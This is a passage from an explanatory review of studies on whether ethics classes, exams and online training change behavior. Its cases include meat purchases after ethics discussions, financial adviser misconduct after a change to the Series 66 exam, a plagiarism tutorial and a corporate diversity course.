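| No class on meat | 30.7% → 30.4% | 52.0% → 53.0% |

These figures favor the film, but they come from very few people. Only 113 of the 730 students had used their cards at restaurants with itemized receipts, and the pandemic closed the dining halls before the researchers could collect more data. After allowing for repeated purchases by the same student, they estimated an odds ratio of 0.68 with the film (plausible range 0.52 to 0.88) and 0.77 without it (0.60 to 0.99). These ranges overlap heavily, so the film may have added a lot or nothing. Schwitzgebel and colleagues conclude that students don't need to see the film to change their behavior. They may well be right, but the result without the film only just reached significance, and it disappears when the analysis includes only the larger purchases.

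The second experiment improves on the first because the researchers registered their hypotheses and main analyses in advance. Its comparison group was weaker, though, because those students weren't randomly assigned and had no alternative lesson. With its small sample, the experiment also had only about an even chance of detecting an effect as large as the first one's, so its estimates may be inflated, as in other small trials. Whether the teaching assistant was vegetarian seems to have mattered little. Meat purchases fell from 30% to 23% among students with vegetarian assistants and from 28% to 23% among the others.

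The pledge makes the follow-up harder to interpret. Every group had the chance to pledge, so the drop in purchases could come partly from the pledge. Classmates could also have influenced one another. The share who pledged ranged from 5% in one discussion group to 79% in another, and one assistant saw a student stand up and announce a pledge, which seemed to encourage others. The effect of such pledges may not last. In a French trial, *The "Eat Less Meat" one-month challenge*, university students who pledged to cut back reduced their meat consumption more than a control group during the month, but three months later the two groups had cut back equally.

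Students' statements were again a poor guide to their purchases. Some students agreed to limit factory-farmed meat to once a week for at least a month. After the class, 32% of their larger purchases still included meat, compared with 47% for students who made no such commitment.

### Three years of lunches at Occidental College

The third experiment took place in economics classes at Occidental College in Los Angeles. Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Vargas Bustamante randomly assigned ten classes to hear a talk about either meat or economic inequality. The meat talk covered climate change for about 25 minutes and health for 20. It included videos and a game about the carbon footprints of foods, gave students a list of plant-based meals in the dining halls, and ended by urging them to eat less meat. The talk was more like a campaign talk than a philosophy discussion. Because the health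 part appealed to self-interest, the trial can't show that moral reasons changed anyone's diet.

Accounts of the first year, which covered about 49,300 lunches and dinners, differ on how long the effect lasted. Schwitzgebel and colleagues report that the share of meals with meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then slowly returned to roughly the old level by the end of the year. The Vegan Society's *Research briefing* reports that the effect was stronger in the first semester but still statistically significant over the full academic year.

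Later data favor the more optimistic account. In *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years*, Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante (2023) analyzed more than 103,000 meals bought by 213 students. Relative to the control classes, the share of meals with meat fell by 4.6 percentage points in the first year, 6.4 in the second and 9.7 in the third, with a drop of 5.6 points over the whole period. The effect probably grew more because of which students remained on campus than because any of them became stricter. Among the 145 students who bought meals in all three years, the drop was already 7.5 points in the first year.

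It is surprising that one 50-minute talk should still affect what students buy for lunch three years later. The trial has good data, with an average of 485 meals per student and menus that hardly changed. But the researchers randomized only ten classes, so a few unusual classes could skew the result, and standard methods often understate the uncertainty with so few groups. The classes also differed at the start, when 59% of meals in the meat-talk classes contained meat, compared with 66% in the others. Jalil and colleagues compared each student's purchases with the same student's earlier ones. This removes a fixed difference between the groups, but not one that would have widened without the talk.

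The talk stressed that beef is worse for the climate than chicken or fish. Yet students reduced beef by 1.9 percentage points, from 18%, and poultry and fish by 3.9 points, from 42%, so both fell by roughly a tenth. They seem to have absorbed a general message to eat less meat more than the details of the argument.

### How far the result generalizes

Most attempts to persuade people to eat less meat achieve less than these classes did. *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* (Green, Smith and Mathur, 2025) pooled 41 randomized studies that measured consumption at least a day after the treatment began. The studies included the Occidental trial but neither Riverside experiment. Across 112 interventions and about 87,000 people, the average reduction was 0.07 standard deviations (plausible range 0.02 to 0.12). If half of all meals contain meat,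 that is a drop of about 3.5 percentage points. Correcting for publication bias reduced the average to 0.01, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

On the same scale, the drop in all purchases was about 0.09 in the first Riverside experiment and 0.14 in the second, and the drop at Occidental was 0.12. Green and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of such interventions have a true effect above 0.1, so the classes did better than average but were not far outside the usual range. Appeals to animal welfare, the subject of the Riverside classes, averaged 0.03, compared with 0.09 for environmental appeals and 0.08 for health appeals.

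Live teaching is one possible reason for the difference. In the meta-analysis, videos had an average effect of 0.01, as did printed and other educational materials. Unlike someone reading a leaflet alone, a student in a class can get an answer to an objection and think about what to eat alongside classmates. But the studies also differed in their audiences and messages, so this comparison can't isolate the value of discussion. None of the three classroom experiments tested a film or a text on its own.

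The average depends heavily on which studies are included. When Green and colleagues added 22 studies that narrowly failed their quality standards, the estimate rose to 0.20. Studies that aimed only to reduce red and processed meat averaged 0.25, but people in those studies may have switched to chicken or fish. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"* (2025) praises the statistics but criticizes the search for studies, which relied on earlier reviews and Google Scholar instead of the standard research databases and so could have missed studies that would shift the average. Sciencenews.dk's *Small on average* describes a broader meta-analysis of 110 articles on diets and food waste that also found small average effects, so the finding of small effects probably doesn't depend on one team's search.

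The receipts recorded only food that students bought on campus, so a student who skipped a burger at noon and cooked one at night would appear to have cut back. At Riverside, the purchases without meat included iced coffees, bottled water and chocolate bars as well as vegetarian meals. The share with meat could fall because students bought more snacks and drinks, even if they ate as much meat as before. The Occidental records are more convincing because they covered main courses at lunch and dinner and showed a 4.1-point increase in vegetarian meals.

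The students with usable records may also have been unusual. In the first Riverside experiment, the researchers could match receipts to 495 of the 903 students in the three courses they analyzed. In the second, they could do so for fewer than one in six. Someone who buys most meals on campus can switch to a vegetarian dish without learning to cook it or persuading a family to eat it. At Occidental, every food station offered at least one vegetarian main course, and Faunalytics' *Saving The Planet, One Meal At A Time* notes that the plant-based meals cost the same as meals with meat.

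Ethics training rarely deals with choices this easy. A student who leaves the class half-convinced can act on it at the next meal, at no extra cost, and can try again the next day after a lapse. Eating meat on four days instead of five counts as a success. Cheating on an exam is different because many students who cheat already believe it is wrong, and the temptation comes when a grade is at stake and nobody is looking. The kind of argument that changes what an undecided student eats may therefore do little to prevent cheating.

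There is a hint of this in the first Riverside experiment, whose control groups also heard a moral argument. Students who read Singer on luxuries were no more likely to condemn luxurious spending than students who had discussed meat, and they expressed less intention to avoid it (d = −0.25). Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that the students may have resented the challenge or realized how much they would have to give up, since Singer counts spending $200 a month on restaurant meals, for example, as a luxury. The same courses, with discussions of the same length, changed opinions about meat but not about luxuries. The researchers didn't measure donations, although later chatbot experiments have, so the students' conduct could have changed even though their opinions did not.

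### Why ethics professors behave like other professors

One class may change what students eat, but Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Joshua Rust found in a series of studies that people who study ethics for a living don't behave unusually well. According to a summary by Schwitzgebel and colleagues, ethicists behaved no better than other professors in giving to charity, donating blood, answering students' emails, staying in touch with their mothers, or refraining from littering and stealing library books. Philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is bad, yet they reported eating it about as often.

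This result is compatible with the classroom experiments, partly because the two kinds of study make different comparisons. The Riverside researchers changed what students read and discussed, then tracked what those students bought. Schwitzgebel and Rust compared people who had already chosen different careers. If ethics attracts people who would otherwise behave a little worse than their colleagues, studying it might improve their behavior without making them behave better than those colleagues.

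Small effects are also easy to miss. Suppose a researcher asks 200 ethicists and 200 other professors whether they ate meat at their last meal, and about half say yes. The groups would need to differ by about 10 percentage points for the researcher to distinguish the difference from chance, so an effect as small as the one at Riverside would usually go undetected. A study that finds ethicists behave no better than other professors can therefore miss a modest improvement, though this can't account for a long series of null results on many kinds of conduct.

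What people study also matters. The students read one article arguing for one act they could perform that day, whereas an ethicist may spend years on the meaning of moral words or on objections to a theory that none of their colleagues follow.

Schwitzgebel and colleagues offer two further explanations. The first, from the philosopher Eddy Nahmias, is that professors may already have made whatever changes philosophy inspires when they were undergraduates. That would explain why another decade of reading has no effect, but it would explain why ethicists eat as much meat as colleagues in other fields only if those colleagues had taken similar classes.

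The other explanation is that people mostly try to behave about as well as those around them. An ethicist's opinions may change while they still eat lunch with the same people, but a student in a discussion group sees a teacher and classmates taking vegetarianism seriously. The large differences in pledging between groups fit this explanation. The Occidental results fit it less well, because students' meat consumption should have drifted back up after the class ended, but it stayed down for three years. Students at a small college may keep eating with their old classmates, though, so this doesn't rule out peer influence.

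## Ethics courses for scientists and financial advisers

Many scientists, unlike ethicists, study ethics because a funder requires it. In the early 1990s, after several serious cases of research misconduct, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made ethics training a condition of some grants. In 2007 Congress told universities to train the students and young researchers who work on National Science Foundation projects. *How is the Impact of Responsible Conduct of Research Education Evaluated?* (van Loon, Crean and colleagues, 2026) reports that research institutions now often make such courses compulsory, at least for doctoral students. The courses cover topics such as who deserves credit as an author, how to store data, how to protect people who take part in experiments, and what to do about a colleague who invents results.

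Online delivery suits compulsory training. A university may have to train thousands of people who arrive at different times of year, and each additional person adds little to the cost of an online module. The software also records who finished, which helps the university show that it has met the requirement. In its 2009 guidance, however, the NIH asked for at least eight hours of contact between teachers and trainees, and in most cases ruled out online courses as the only form of instruction.

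### Larger gains in knowledge than in judgment

Antes and colleagues combined 26 evaluations of science ethics programs in 2009 and found modest benefits overall. The size of the benefit depended partly on the test used, and courses tended to look better when their instructors had also written the evaluation. These instructors may have been better teachers, or they may have chosen tests that closely matched their lessons.

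Business ethics courses did worse. Waples, Antes and colleagues (2009) combined results from 25 programs in *A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction* and found a minimal impact on perceptions, awareness and behavior. A later meta-analysis, *What is working, what is not, and what we need to know*, reports better results for workshops and for focused training for professionals, but it also reports considerable problems with many of the outcome measures.

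Ethics courses for scientists looked more effective when Watts and colleagues reviewed them again in 2017, using 66 studies of 106 courses and 10,069 participants. The average effect depended heavily on what the test measured.

| What the test measured | Average effect (d) | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.78 | 27 |
| Moral reasoning | 0.39 | 47 |
| Moral judgment | 0.25 | 13 |

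Knowledge improved about three times as much as moral judgment. For example, *Ethics Instruction Increases Graduate Students' Responsible Conduct of Research Knowledge* (2009) followed 48 graduate students in health-related fields through a semester-long course. They knew more about the rules of research at the end, but their scores on a standard test of moral judgment hadn't improved significantly.

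Steele, Mulhearn and colleagues note in *How Do We Know What Works?* that positive averages have led people to conclude that ethics training works, although its effectiveness varies considerably between programs. Also, with Wu and Liu's correlation of .24, an average gain of 0.39 in reasoning would predict a gain of only about 0.09 in behavior.

Oddly, courses of less than eight hours in the 2017 review had a larger average effect (0.61) than courses of 16 hours or more (0.39). Katsarov and colleagues (2022) suggested that short courses mostly tested knowledge, which people can learn quickly, while long courses more often tried to improve judgment. When they analyzed knowledge and judgment separately, course length made no detectable difference to either.

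Their own meta-analysis covered only 30 of the 66 studies in the 2017 review. It left out the other 36 because they examined courses that didn't deal with research ethics, such as professional ethics courses for nurses. The best predictor of success was practice with concrete cases in which learners had to work out how they would handle a problem, including the pressures and emotions involved. Role play and interactive stories could both provide this. Courses in which students debated cases more impersonally did less well, though many teachers consider such debate the best method.

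Katsarov and colleagues also found that teaching official guidelines increased knowledge but not judgment, and that courses did better overall when students didn't have to apply guidelines. They suggest that people may resist conclusions they haven't reached for themselves. An earlier review had found instead that effective courses explained the rules and stressed their importance.

These findings about teaching methods are tentative because Katsarov and colleagues tried hundreds of statistical models on 30 mostly small studies and kept the ones that fitted best. Their model for judgment accounted for 98% of the variation between studies that chance couldn't explain, but models chosen this way usually fit the original studies much better than they fit new ones. It is plausible that practice works better, but a school or university would need an experiment to confirm it.

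People in mandatory courses gained less knowledge than people in voluntary ones. Volunteers are probably more interested to begin with, so this doesn't show that requiring a course makes it worse. But if a university requires a course for everyone, its students may learn less than the average from voluntary courses suggests.

### What online courses do well

Todd and colleagues used the same 66 studies to compare online, face-to-face and hybrid courses. Hybrid courses had the largest effects overall. Online courses did best when they kept to rules and compliance. Face-to-face courses were better for teaching decision-making skills, such as predicting the consequences of a choice or noticing how emotions affect it.

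This division of labor makes sense. A module can present a rule about authorship and test whether the learner remembers it. Its fixed screens are less able to help a doctoral student who knows the rule but is afraid to tell a senior professor that he shouldn't be listed as an author. In a classroom, the student can rehearse that conversation, and a teacher can point out what she has overlooked.

Even so, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the medium, because online and classroom courses also differ in their students, content, length and tests. Suppose that both kinds of course raise knowledge by 0.78 and judgment by 0.25. If 80% of the results for online courses came from knowledge tests, compared with 20% for classroom courses, and the rest came from judgment tests, the average effects would be 0.67 online and 0.36 in classrooms. Online teaching would look almost twice as good only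 because more of its results came from knowledge tests.

Hybrid courses raise a similar problem, because a teacher who builds an online module and also leads discussions has probably put more work into the course than a teacher who does only one of these, and students may spend more time on it. Todd and colleagues also examined 67 kinds of content across three formats, or 201 combinations, using data from 106 courses. A single course can cover many kinds of content, but some combinations would still have looked unusually good or bad by chance.

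When Katsarov and colleagues accounted for other features of the courses, hybrids no longer had a detectable advantage over purely online or purely classroom courses. Few of their studies tested hybrids, so they could have missed a real advantage. They found that individual study worked best for knowledge, which fits Todd's result, since most online modules are individual study.

A direct test of the medium would randomly assign students to take a course on a screen or in a classroom, with the same syllabus, hours and test. To learn which version makes better scientists, researchers would also need to examine the students' later conduct, for instance by checking their lab records or the author lists on their papers.

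### Few measures of what scientists do

Katsarov and colleagues sorted results into behavior, knowledge, attitudes, sensitivity (noticing ethical problems) and judgment. Gains tended to be larger in behavior and knowledge than in the other three. Taken at face value, this would mean that courses change behavior more than judgment.

But "behavior" in this analysis included planned behavior, moral courage and people's confidence that they could do the right thing, as well as actual behavior. A student who said she would report a colleague's fraud could count toward the behavior average without having faced the choice. The analysis also left out studies purely about plagiarism, which is one of the easiest kinds of misconduct to record and has been studied in a randomized trial of an online tutorial.

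Van Loon and colleagues looked for every measure that researchers had used or developed to evaluate training in research conduct between 1990 and March 2023, and found 162 relevant articles. In 112 of these, the authors didn't describe their measure as validated. A validated measure is one that someone has checked to see whether it gives consistent results and measures what it should. After adding four measures that experts suggested and dropping general tests such as the Defining Issues Test, the reviewers had 15 measures about research practice with at least some evidence of validity, but only three with strong evidence.

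All 15 measures consist of questions for people to answer, so none of them records conduct. Some of the questions are about behavior, such as how often the head of a laboratory discusses problems with a study's procedures, but the answers are still people's reports. Nobody had shown that scores on any of the measures correlate with a related outcome, a property psychologists call criterion validity. For a test on citation rules, the obvious outcome would be whether high scorers cite their sources correctly.

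Most of the existing evidence was about internal consistency. For 11 of the measures, researchers reported Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that is high when people who score well on one question also tend to score well on the others. A questionnaire could easily have a high alpha while measuring how much people want to look honest. No one had reported giving any of the measures twice, without a course in between, to see whether scores stay stable. Without that information or a control group, it is hard to tell how much of a rise in scores after a course comes from the course and how much from having seen the questions before.

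Some of the measures are also out of date. None has a question about using AI to write a paper, or about paper mills, which sell fake research articles to scientists who need publications. A scientist could therefore score perfectly and still be unprepared for either temptation.

Studies that directly test whether people with ethics education commit less research misconduct have had mixed results, according to *Reliability and validation of an attitude scale regarding responsible conduct in research*. This isn't surprising, because serious misconduct is rare and scientists hide it. A course of 50 people would probably contain no known case whether or not the teaching worked. To detect an effect, researchers need a much larger group and an authority that keeps records on everyone in it.

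### A change in an exam for financial advisers

American financial regulators publish a database called BrokerCheck that lists complaints and disciplinary actions against individual brokers and advisers. About one in 12 of them has some misconduct on record, according to *Study finds ethics can be taught—in finance, at least* (Sutherland, 2020). The offenses range from failing to tell a customer about a risk to forging signatures and stealing.

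A financial representative who wants to sell investment advice must first register as an adviser, which involves passing a set of exams. One of them, the Series 66, has two parts. The part on rules and ethics covers record-keeping, how advisers may charge, when they may hold a client's money, and the fiduciary duty, the obligation to put the client's interests before their own. The *Uniform Combined State Law Examination (Series 66) Exam Specifications and Outline* (2011), from NASAA, the association of state securities regulators, lists topics for the technical part such as financial ratios, types of risk and the present value of future payments.

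Until the end of 2009, rules and ethics made up 80% of the questions on the advisers' qualifying exam. From January 1, 2010, they made up 50%, because people in the industry had called for more technical training. *Can ethics be taught?* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020) used this change as a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that treats similar people differently. An adviser who qualified in late 2009 had to study more ethics than one who qualified a few months later.

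The researchers began with records on nearly 1.2 million representatives and advisers who worked between 2007 and 2017. They identified which version of the exam each adviser had passed and looked for misconduct in each later year. Simply comparing everyone who passed before 2010 with everyone who passed afterwards would have been misleading, because the two groups might have worked for different firms or in different places. A bank that pushes its staff to sell unsuitable products will get many complaints whichever exam they took.

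They therefore compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same location in the same year. In effect, they checked which of two people in one office in 2014, one with the old exam and one with the new, was more likely to have misconduct recorded that year. This removes the influence of anything the two share, including their manager, the local economy and that year's stock market. The researchers also adjusted for differences in experience.

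Advisers who had passed the old exam were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct in a given year. The absolute difference depends on how common misconduct is. Suppose 4 in 1,000 advisers who passed the new exam commit recorded misconduct in a year. The figure for the old exam would then be 3 in 1,000, a difference of 0.1 percentage points and an effect size of roughly 0.02. A randomized trial would need about 55,000 advisers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this. The benefit would still be worth having, because it would prevent about 100 cases a year among 100,000 advisers.

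The old exam might have taught advisers more of the rules, so that they broke fewer by accident, without making them more ethical. Walsh explains in an MIT Sloan article, also called *Can ethics be taught?*, that the researchers checked this by looking separately at offenses such as fraud and theft, which everyone knows are wrong. The old exam was associated with fewer of these offenses too. Kowaleski and colleagues conclude that it changed what advisers regarded as acceptable, not only which rules they knew.

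That conclusion is reasonable, but fear could produce the same pattern, because studying a long list of prohibited practices may make someone think more about getting caught. In an MIT Sloan press release, Sutherland says that ethics training can work by making advisers value their reputation more, as well as by making misconduct feel worse. Concern for reputation is a selfish motive, though the motive may not matter to clients whose savings are safe.

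### How far to trust the exam result

Nobody assigned the two exams at random, and in any given year, everyone who took the old exam has been qualified for longer than everyone who took the new one. The researchers could compare advisers with equal experience in the industry, because people take the exam at different points in their careers, but they couldn't compare old-exam and new-exam advisers who had been qualified for the same length of time in the same year.

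This could bias the result in either direction. Advisers who qualified earlier may have more clients and so attract more complaints, which would make the old exam look less effective than it was. But firms have had more time to dismiss the dishonest ones. About half of advisers lose their jobs after misconduct, and if many of the worst advisers who took the old exam had already left the industry, those who remained would look unusually honest.

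Other things may have changed on the same day as the exam. According to RIA Compliance Consultants' *Recent Changes Regarding the Series 65 and Series 66 Examinations* (2010), the pass mark for a related exam, the Series 65, rose from 68.5% to 72% on January 1, 2010. If the Series 66 also became harder to pass, the people who qualified afterwards would have differed in more than how much ethics they had studied. But this objection seems fairly weak, since there's no obvious reason people who can pass a harder exam would steal more.

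A better objection is that the new exam replaced ethics questions with technical ones, so the difference in misconduct could come partly from the added material. Advisers who know more about complicated investments may sell more of them, and customers who lose money on something they didn't understand are likely to complain. Fraud and theft are harder to explain this way. The extra technical training may also have had benefits that the misconduct records don't show, and Sutherland acknowledges that the researchers didn't test whether it led to better investment recommendations.

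The misconduct records are incomplete. Investors often take a long time to notice that an adviser has cheated them, and some never do. Brokers can also ask arbitrators to delete complaints from their files. Between 2007 and 2016, they tried to remove about 12% of the allegations against them, and arbitrators agreed in 84% of the cases they decided on the merits. An adviser who has studied the rules closely might also be better at keeping the paperwork that defeats a complaint, so part of the apparent drop in misconduct could be a drop in successful complaints.

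Resignations help to answer this, because they are also recorded and have nothing to do with escaping complaints. In 2016 the public learned that Wells Fargo staff had opened millions of fake accounts to meet sales targets. Among the bank's advisers, those who had passed the old exam were the most likely to leave afterwards. Across the industry, they were also 6.5% more likely to leave firms where a major scandal was about to break, according to Walsh. They may have been less willing to tolerate what they saw, or quicker to protect their own careers.

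People who fail the exam can't sell investment advice, so they have a stronger reason to study than people in most compulsory ethics training. A scientist, for example, can often click through a module without paying attention. Every adviser in the comparison also had to learn a good deal about rules and ethics, since these topics made up half the questions even on the new exam. The result is an estimate of what more ethics content adds to a serious exam, so a university can't assume that its own module will reduce misconduct by a quarter.

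The least experienced advisers responded most to the exam. Those with earlier misconduct on their records, who are about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, behaved much the same whichever version they had passed. Advisers at firms where misconduct was common often showed no benefit either. The researchers suggest that misconduct spreads among colleagues. If so, a new adviser who learned from the exam to put clients first may stop doing so in an office where nobody else does.

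## An online plagiarism tutorial and an online diversity course

Unlike the financial regulators, universities that collect essays online can assign a training module to randomly chosen classes and then check every paper for copied text. *Rational Ignorance in Education* (Dee and Jacob, 2010) describes such an experiment at a highly selective American college, where students who took a plagiarism tutorial copied less. *The mixed effects of online diversity training* (Chang, Milkman and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar experiment at a global company, which gave employees an online course on stereotypes and then recorded whom they chose to mentor and praise. Those who took the course gave more supportive answers on a survey, but as a group their behavior changed little.

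### Eighteen screens on plagiarism

In fall 2007, Dee and Jacob recruited 28 courses in the social sciences and humanities, with 573 students. They paired similar courses and randomly assigned one in each pair to get the tutorial. Students in the tutorial courses couldn't upload an essay until they had clicked through 18 screens. The screens defined plagiarism, showed source passages next to correct and incorrect uses of them, and gave advice such as taking careful notes and not procrastinating. A nine-question quiz followed, with an explanation of each answer. More than 97% of the students finished. Students in the other courses uploaded their essays without a tutorial, and no student in either group knew about the study.

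The researchers ran all 1,259 papers through Turnitin, a program that compares essays with a large database of web pages, books and articles. Many papers with high scores contained no plagiarism. In some cases, for instance, the program had flagged an indented quotation as copying. Reviewers therefore read the suspicious passages themselves. Nearly all the plagiarism they found consisted of sentences or parts of sentences that students had copied without attribution.

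The reviewers found plagiarism in 3.3% of the papers from the control courses. In the tutorial courses, the figure was about 1.3%, according to J-PAL's summary of the trial, *Student Plagiarism and Rational Ignorance in the United States*. That is a drop of roughly two-thirds, or about 20 fewer plagiarized papers in every thousand. The standardized effect size is only about 0.13 because plagiarism was rare to begin with.

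The estimate is also imprecise because plagiarism was rare, so the result depends on about 30 plagiarized papers. After adjusting for differences between students, Dee and Jacob estimated a drop of 2.3 percentage points, with a plausible range of roughly 0.5 to 4. The result fell just short of statistical significance under one of their methods for handling the small number of courses. The cleanest comparison is between paired courses taught by the same professor. There the drop was only 1.1 points and could easily have been chance, though these pairs supplied only a third of the papers.

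The results across all 14 pairs are more reassuring. The control course had more plagiarism in 11 pairs and less in one, and neither course had any in the other two. If the tutorial had no effect, a split at least this lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time.

Most of the students who changed had relatively low scores on the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The average at this college was 1407, compared with 1017 nationally. Students who scored below 1200 made up just under a tenth of the sample. Without the tutorial, about 14% of their papers contained plagiarism. The tutorial reduced this by about 10 percentage points, so this group accounts for nearly half of the overall drop.

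Dee and Jacob infer that the tutorial might do more good at a typical college, where they predict that students with average scores would plagiarize in 17.7% of papers. The prediction is shaky because nearly all the students they observed had higher scores than that. A student with a score of 1,000 may also be more tempted to copy when trying to keep up with classmates who average 1,400 than they would be elsewhere.

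### Teaching the rule or raising the fear of getting caught

A tutorial that explains a rule can stop students from breaking it out of ignorance, but students who understand the rule and break it anyway need a reason to obey it.

Dee and Jacob think that most of the plagiarism in their study came from rational ignorance, the economists' term for not learning something because it seems to take more effort than it is worth. Professors rarely look hard for copied text and tend to punish it lightly, so students have little reason to study the rules on quotation unless a compulsory tutorial makes them.

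To check this, the researchers surveyed the students about a month after the semester ended, and 51% replied. Nearly everyone in the tutorial courses answered all three true-or-false questions about plagiarism correctly, compared with 87% in the control courses. Students who had taken the tutorial were also slightly more likely to say they understood what plagiarism is, but not significantly more likely to think their professor would detect or report it.

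The evidence that students learned something is fairly good, but the evidence that the tutorial didn't make them more afraid of being caught is weak. On a five-point scale, belief that the professor would detect plagiarism was 0.08 higher in the tutorial courses, with a plausible range from about 0.35 lower to 0.5 higher. That range is wide enough to include a real increase in fear. When the researchers adjusted for differences between courses in another way, a combined measure of expected detection and punishment did rise significantly. The survey was also anonymous, so nobody could check whether the students who learned the rules were the ones who stopped copying.

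Students who took the tutorial didn't report starting their essays earlier, although it had advised them to, and they didn't report taking more care to avoid plagiarism. The advice on work habits therefore probably had little effect. More likely, some students learned for the first time that a borrowed sentence needs quotation marks even when the essay lists its source. Plagiarism was about two-thirds lower than in the control courses, so the ignorance that the tutorial corrected could account for at most that share of the control courses' plagiarism, and for less if fear contributed to the drop. The remaining third came from students who were unwilling to follow the rules or still confused about them.

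Later research on plagiarism lessons has not settled how often they work. In *An Online Tutorial Vs. Pre-Recorded Lecture For Reducing Incidents Of Plagiarism*, Henslee, Goldsmith and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 33 psychology students to one of the two formats. Afterwards, 5 of the 17 in the tutorial group and 4 of the 16 in the lecture group plagiarized an assignment. The experiment was far too small to show which format works better, and it had no untrained group, so it can't show whether either one works.

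Still, every student in that study had to score 100% on a quiz about academic integrity, and more than a quarter of them plagiarized anyway. Some needed up to nine attempts at the quiz, and students who needed more attempts were more likely to plagiarize. These students may have reached 100% by guessing, so a perfect score on a compulsory quiz may not show that a student knows the material.

Many universities rely on detection instead of teaching. Evidence for detection software is hard to interpret. Dee told Inside Higher Ed that a university that adopts it may tighten other policies at the same time. Dench and Joyce (2022), in *Information and Credible Sanctions in Curbing Online Cheating Among Undergraduates*, avoided this problem with a randomized experiment. Telling students that instructors could detect plagiarism had little effect, but telling them that instructors had caught them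 and put them on a watch list reduced later cheating attempts by at least 65%.

Those students evidently could do the work honestly, or at least stop cheating, once the risk became real to them. That suggests they had been unwilling more than ignorant, although some may not have known that what they had done counted as cheating until they got the notice. The failure of the general warning is harder to interpret because, as Georgia Tech notes in an account of the experiment, the instructors couldn't confirm that students had read it.

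### An hour on stereotypes at a global company

In early 2017, the company in Chang and colleagues' experiment invited 10,983 salaried employees to take a voluntary online course in inclusive leadership. The 3,016 people who began it, from 63 countries, were randomly assigned to different versions. In the main version, employees learned how stereotypes affect decisions at work, took a test of how quickly they associated men and women with careers, and practiced ways to avoid bias in realistic situations. Some took a form of this version that dealt only with gender, and others took one that also mentioned race, age and other characteristics, but the two forms had similar results. The control group took a course of the same length and style on listening well and making colleagues feel safe to speak up. The course typically took 68 minutes.

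At the end of the course, the employees answered questions about their attitudes. Compared with the control group, those who had studied stereotypes were more supportive of women (by 0.15 standard deviations), more willing to admit that they were as biased as other people (0.22), and more likely to choose inclusive responses to workplace scenarios (0.15). Outside the United States, support for women rose by 0.23 and inclusive responses by 0.21. Among American employees, who were more supportive to begin with, neither measure changed detectably.

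These gains may be partly demand effects. To measure behavior, the company therefore ran three programs over the following months that had no visible connection to the course. It invited employees to nominate colleagues to mentor or get to know over coffee, to nominate colleagues for recognition of excellent work, and to volunteer for a 15-minute phone call with a new hire. The invitation randomly featured either a male or a female new hire.

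| Conduct | Weeks after enrollment closed | Effect on all employees | Groups with signs of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominating women for coffee and mentoring | 3 | 0.003 more women per employee | American women: 0.20 more |
| Nominating women for recognition | 6 | 0.002 more women per employee | American employees: 0.012 more, not quite significant |
| Volunteering to call a female rather than a male new hire | 14 | 4.7 points more, not significant | Women in all countries: 12.7 points more |

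The first overall result is close to a true null, since the largest plausible increase is about one extra nomination of a woman for every 18 employees. The phone-call result is much less precise and is compatible with an increase of up to 12 points.

The largest subgroup effect was on American women. For every five who took the course on stereotypes, one additional woman received an invitation to coffee. Chang and colleagues made about a dozen such subgroup comparisons, so one or two could look significant by chance. The phone-call result for women (p = 0.047) could well be one of them, but the mentoring result (p = 0.001) is too strong to dismiss as chance.

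But that result came mainly from American women seeking out senior colleagues of either sex. After reading about the obstacles women face at work, they apparently looked for people who could help them. That may help their careers, but companies usually want diversity training to make people in powerful groups treat others more fairly. The results on race were similar. American employees who took the course nominated slightly more members of racial minorities for recognition, but the increase came from minority employees, and white employees didn't change.

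Chang and colleagues propose that attitudes have to change before behavior can, so an hour of training would improve the attitudes of people who are not yet supportive and change the behavior of people who already are. When they divided the employees into 86 groups by country and gender, attitudes did improve more in the less supportive groups, and mentoring changed more in the more supportive ones.

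Self-interest may also be part of the explanation, since American women were very supportive and likely to benefit from a senior mentor. It can't be the whole explanation, because women in other countries also stood to benefit and responded much less.

The comparison with the control group could have hidden some of the course's benefit. The control group studied listening, which may itself lead people to treat colleagues better, and the researchers sent both groups the same text messages about inclusive leadership for 12 weeks. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding lessons on stereotypes to general leadership training, which is probably smaller than their effect compared with no training.

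### Why the tutorial changed more

In both experiments, new information changed the conduct of people who already had a motive to use it. The students who copied by mistake already wanted to hand in acceptable work, and the American women in the diversity experiment had their own motive. Most of the other employees gained nothing by choosing different people for coffee, and the course gave them little reason to act on what they learned.

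The tutorial also taught a much more specific act than the diversity course did. A student can compare a paragraph with its source and add the missing quotation marks, and a reviewer can later check whether they did. An employee who nominates two men for mentoring hasn't broken any rule and may have had good reasons for choosing them. Even an employee who accepts the course's lesson has to work out how it applies to that choice. The course might also have improved conduct that nobody recorded, such as who gets interrupted in meetings.

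Lawthong (2025) reports a result that fits this explanation. Students who took a package of lessons on plagiarism gained more knowledge than a control group did, but not more awareness of the problem. Students who received feedback on their own research proposals showed more ethical research behavior than students who received none. Feedback on a proposal shows a student exactly what to correct, but also that somebody is checking the work.

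Timing may matter too. Students had to finish the tutorial before they could hand in an essay, so they took it at most a few months before they might be tempted to plagiarize, and late starters took it only minutes before uploading their work. At the company, up to 20 weeks passed between the course and the last of the three programs. The results don't show a steady decline over that time. The program at six weeks showed, if anything, a smaller effect than the one at 14, although the three measures are too different to show much about whether the effect faded.

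*Behaviorally designed training leads to more diverse hiring*, by Arslan, Chang and colleagues, describes a newer experiment with training designed to be better timed and more specific. Managers at a global engineering firm received an email from senior executives just before choosing whom to interview. It linked to a seven-minute video that asked them to consider which perspectives their team lacked. The researchers analyzed 10,433 job openings from the second half of 2022, including those whose managers hadn't watched the video. Sending the video increased the chance that a person on the shortlist was a woman by 3.0 percentage points, a relative increase of 12%. It had no significant effect on the hiring of women, but it increased the hiring of foreign nationals by 2.1 percentage points.

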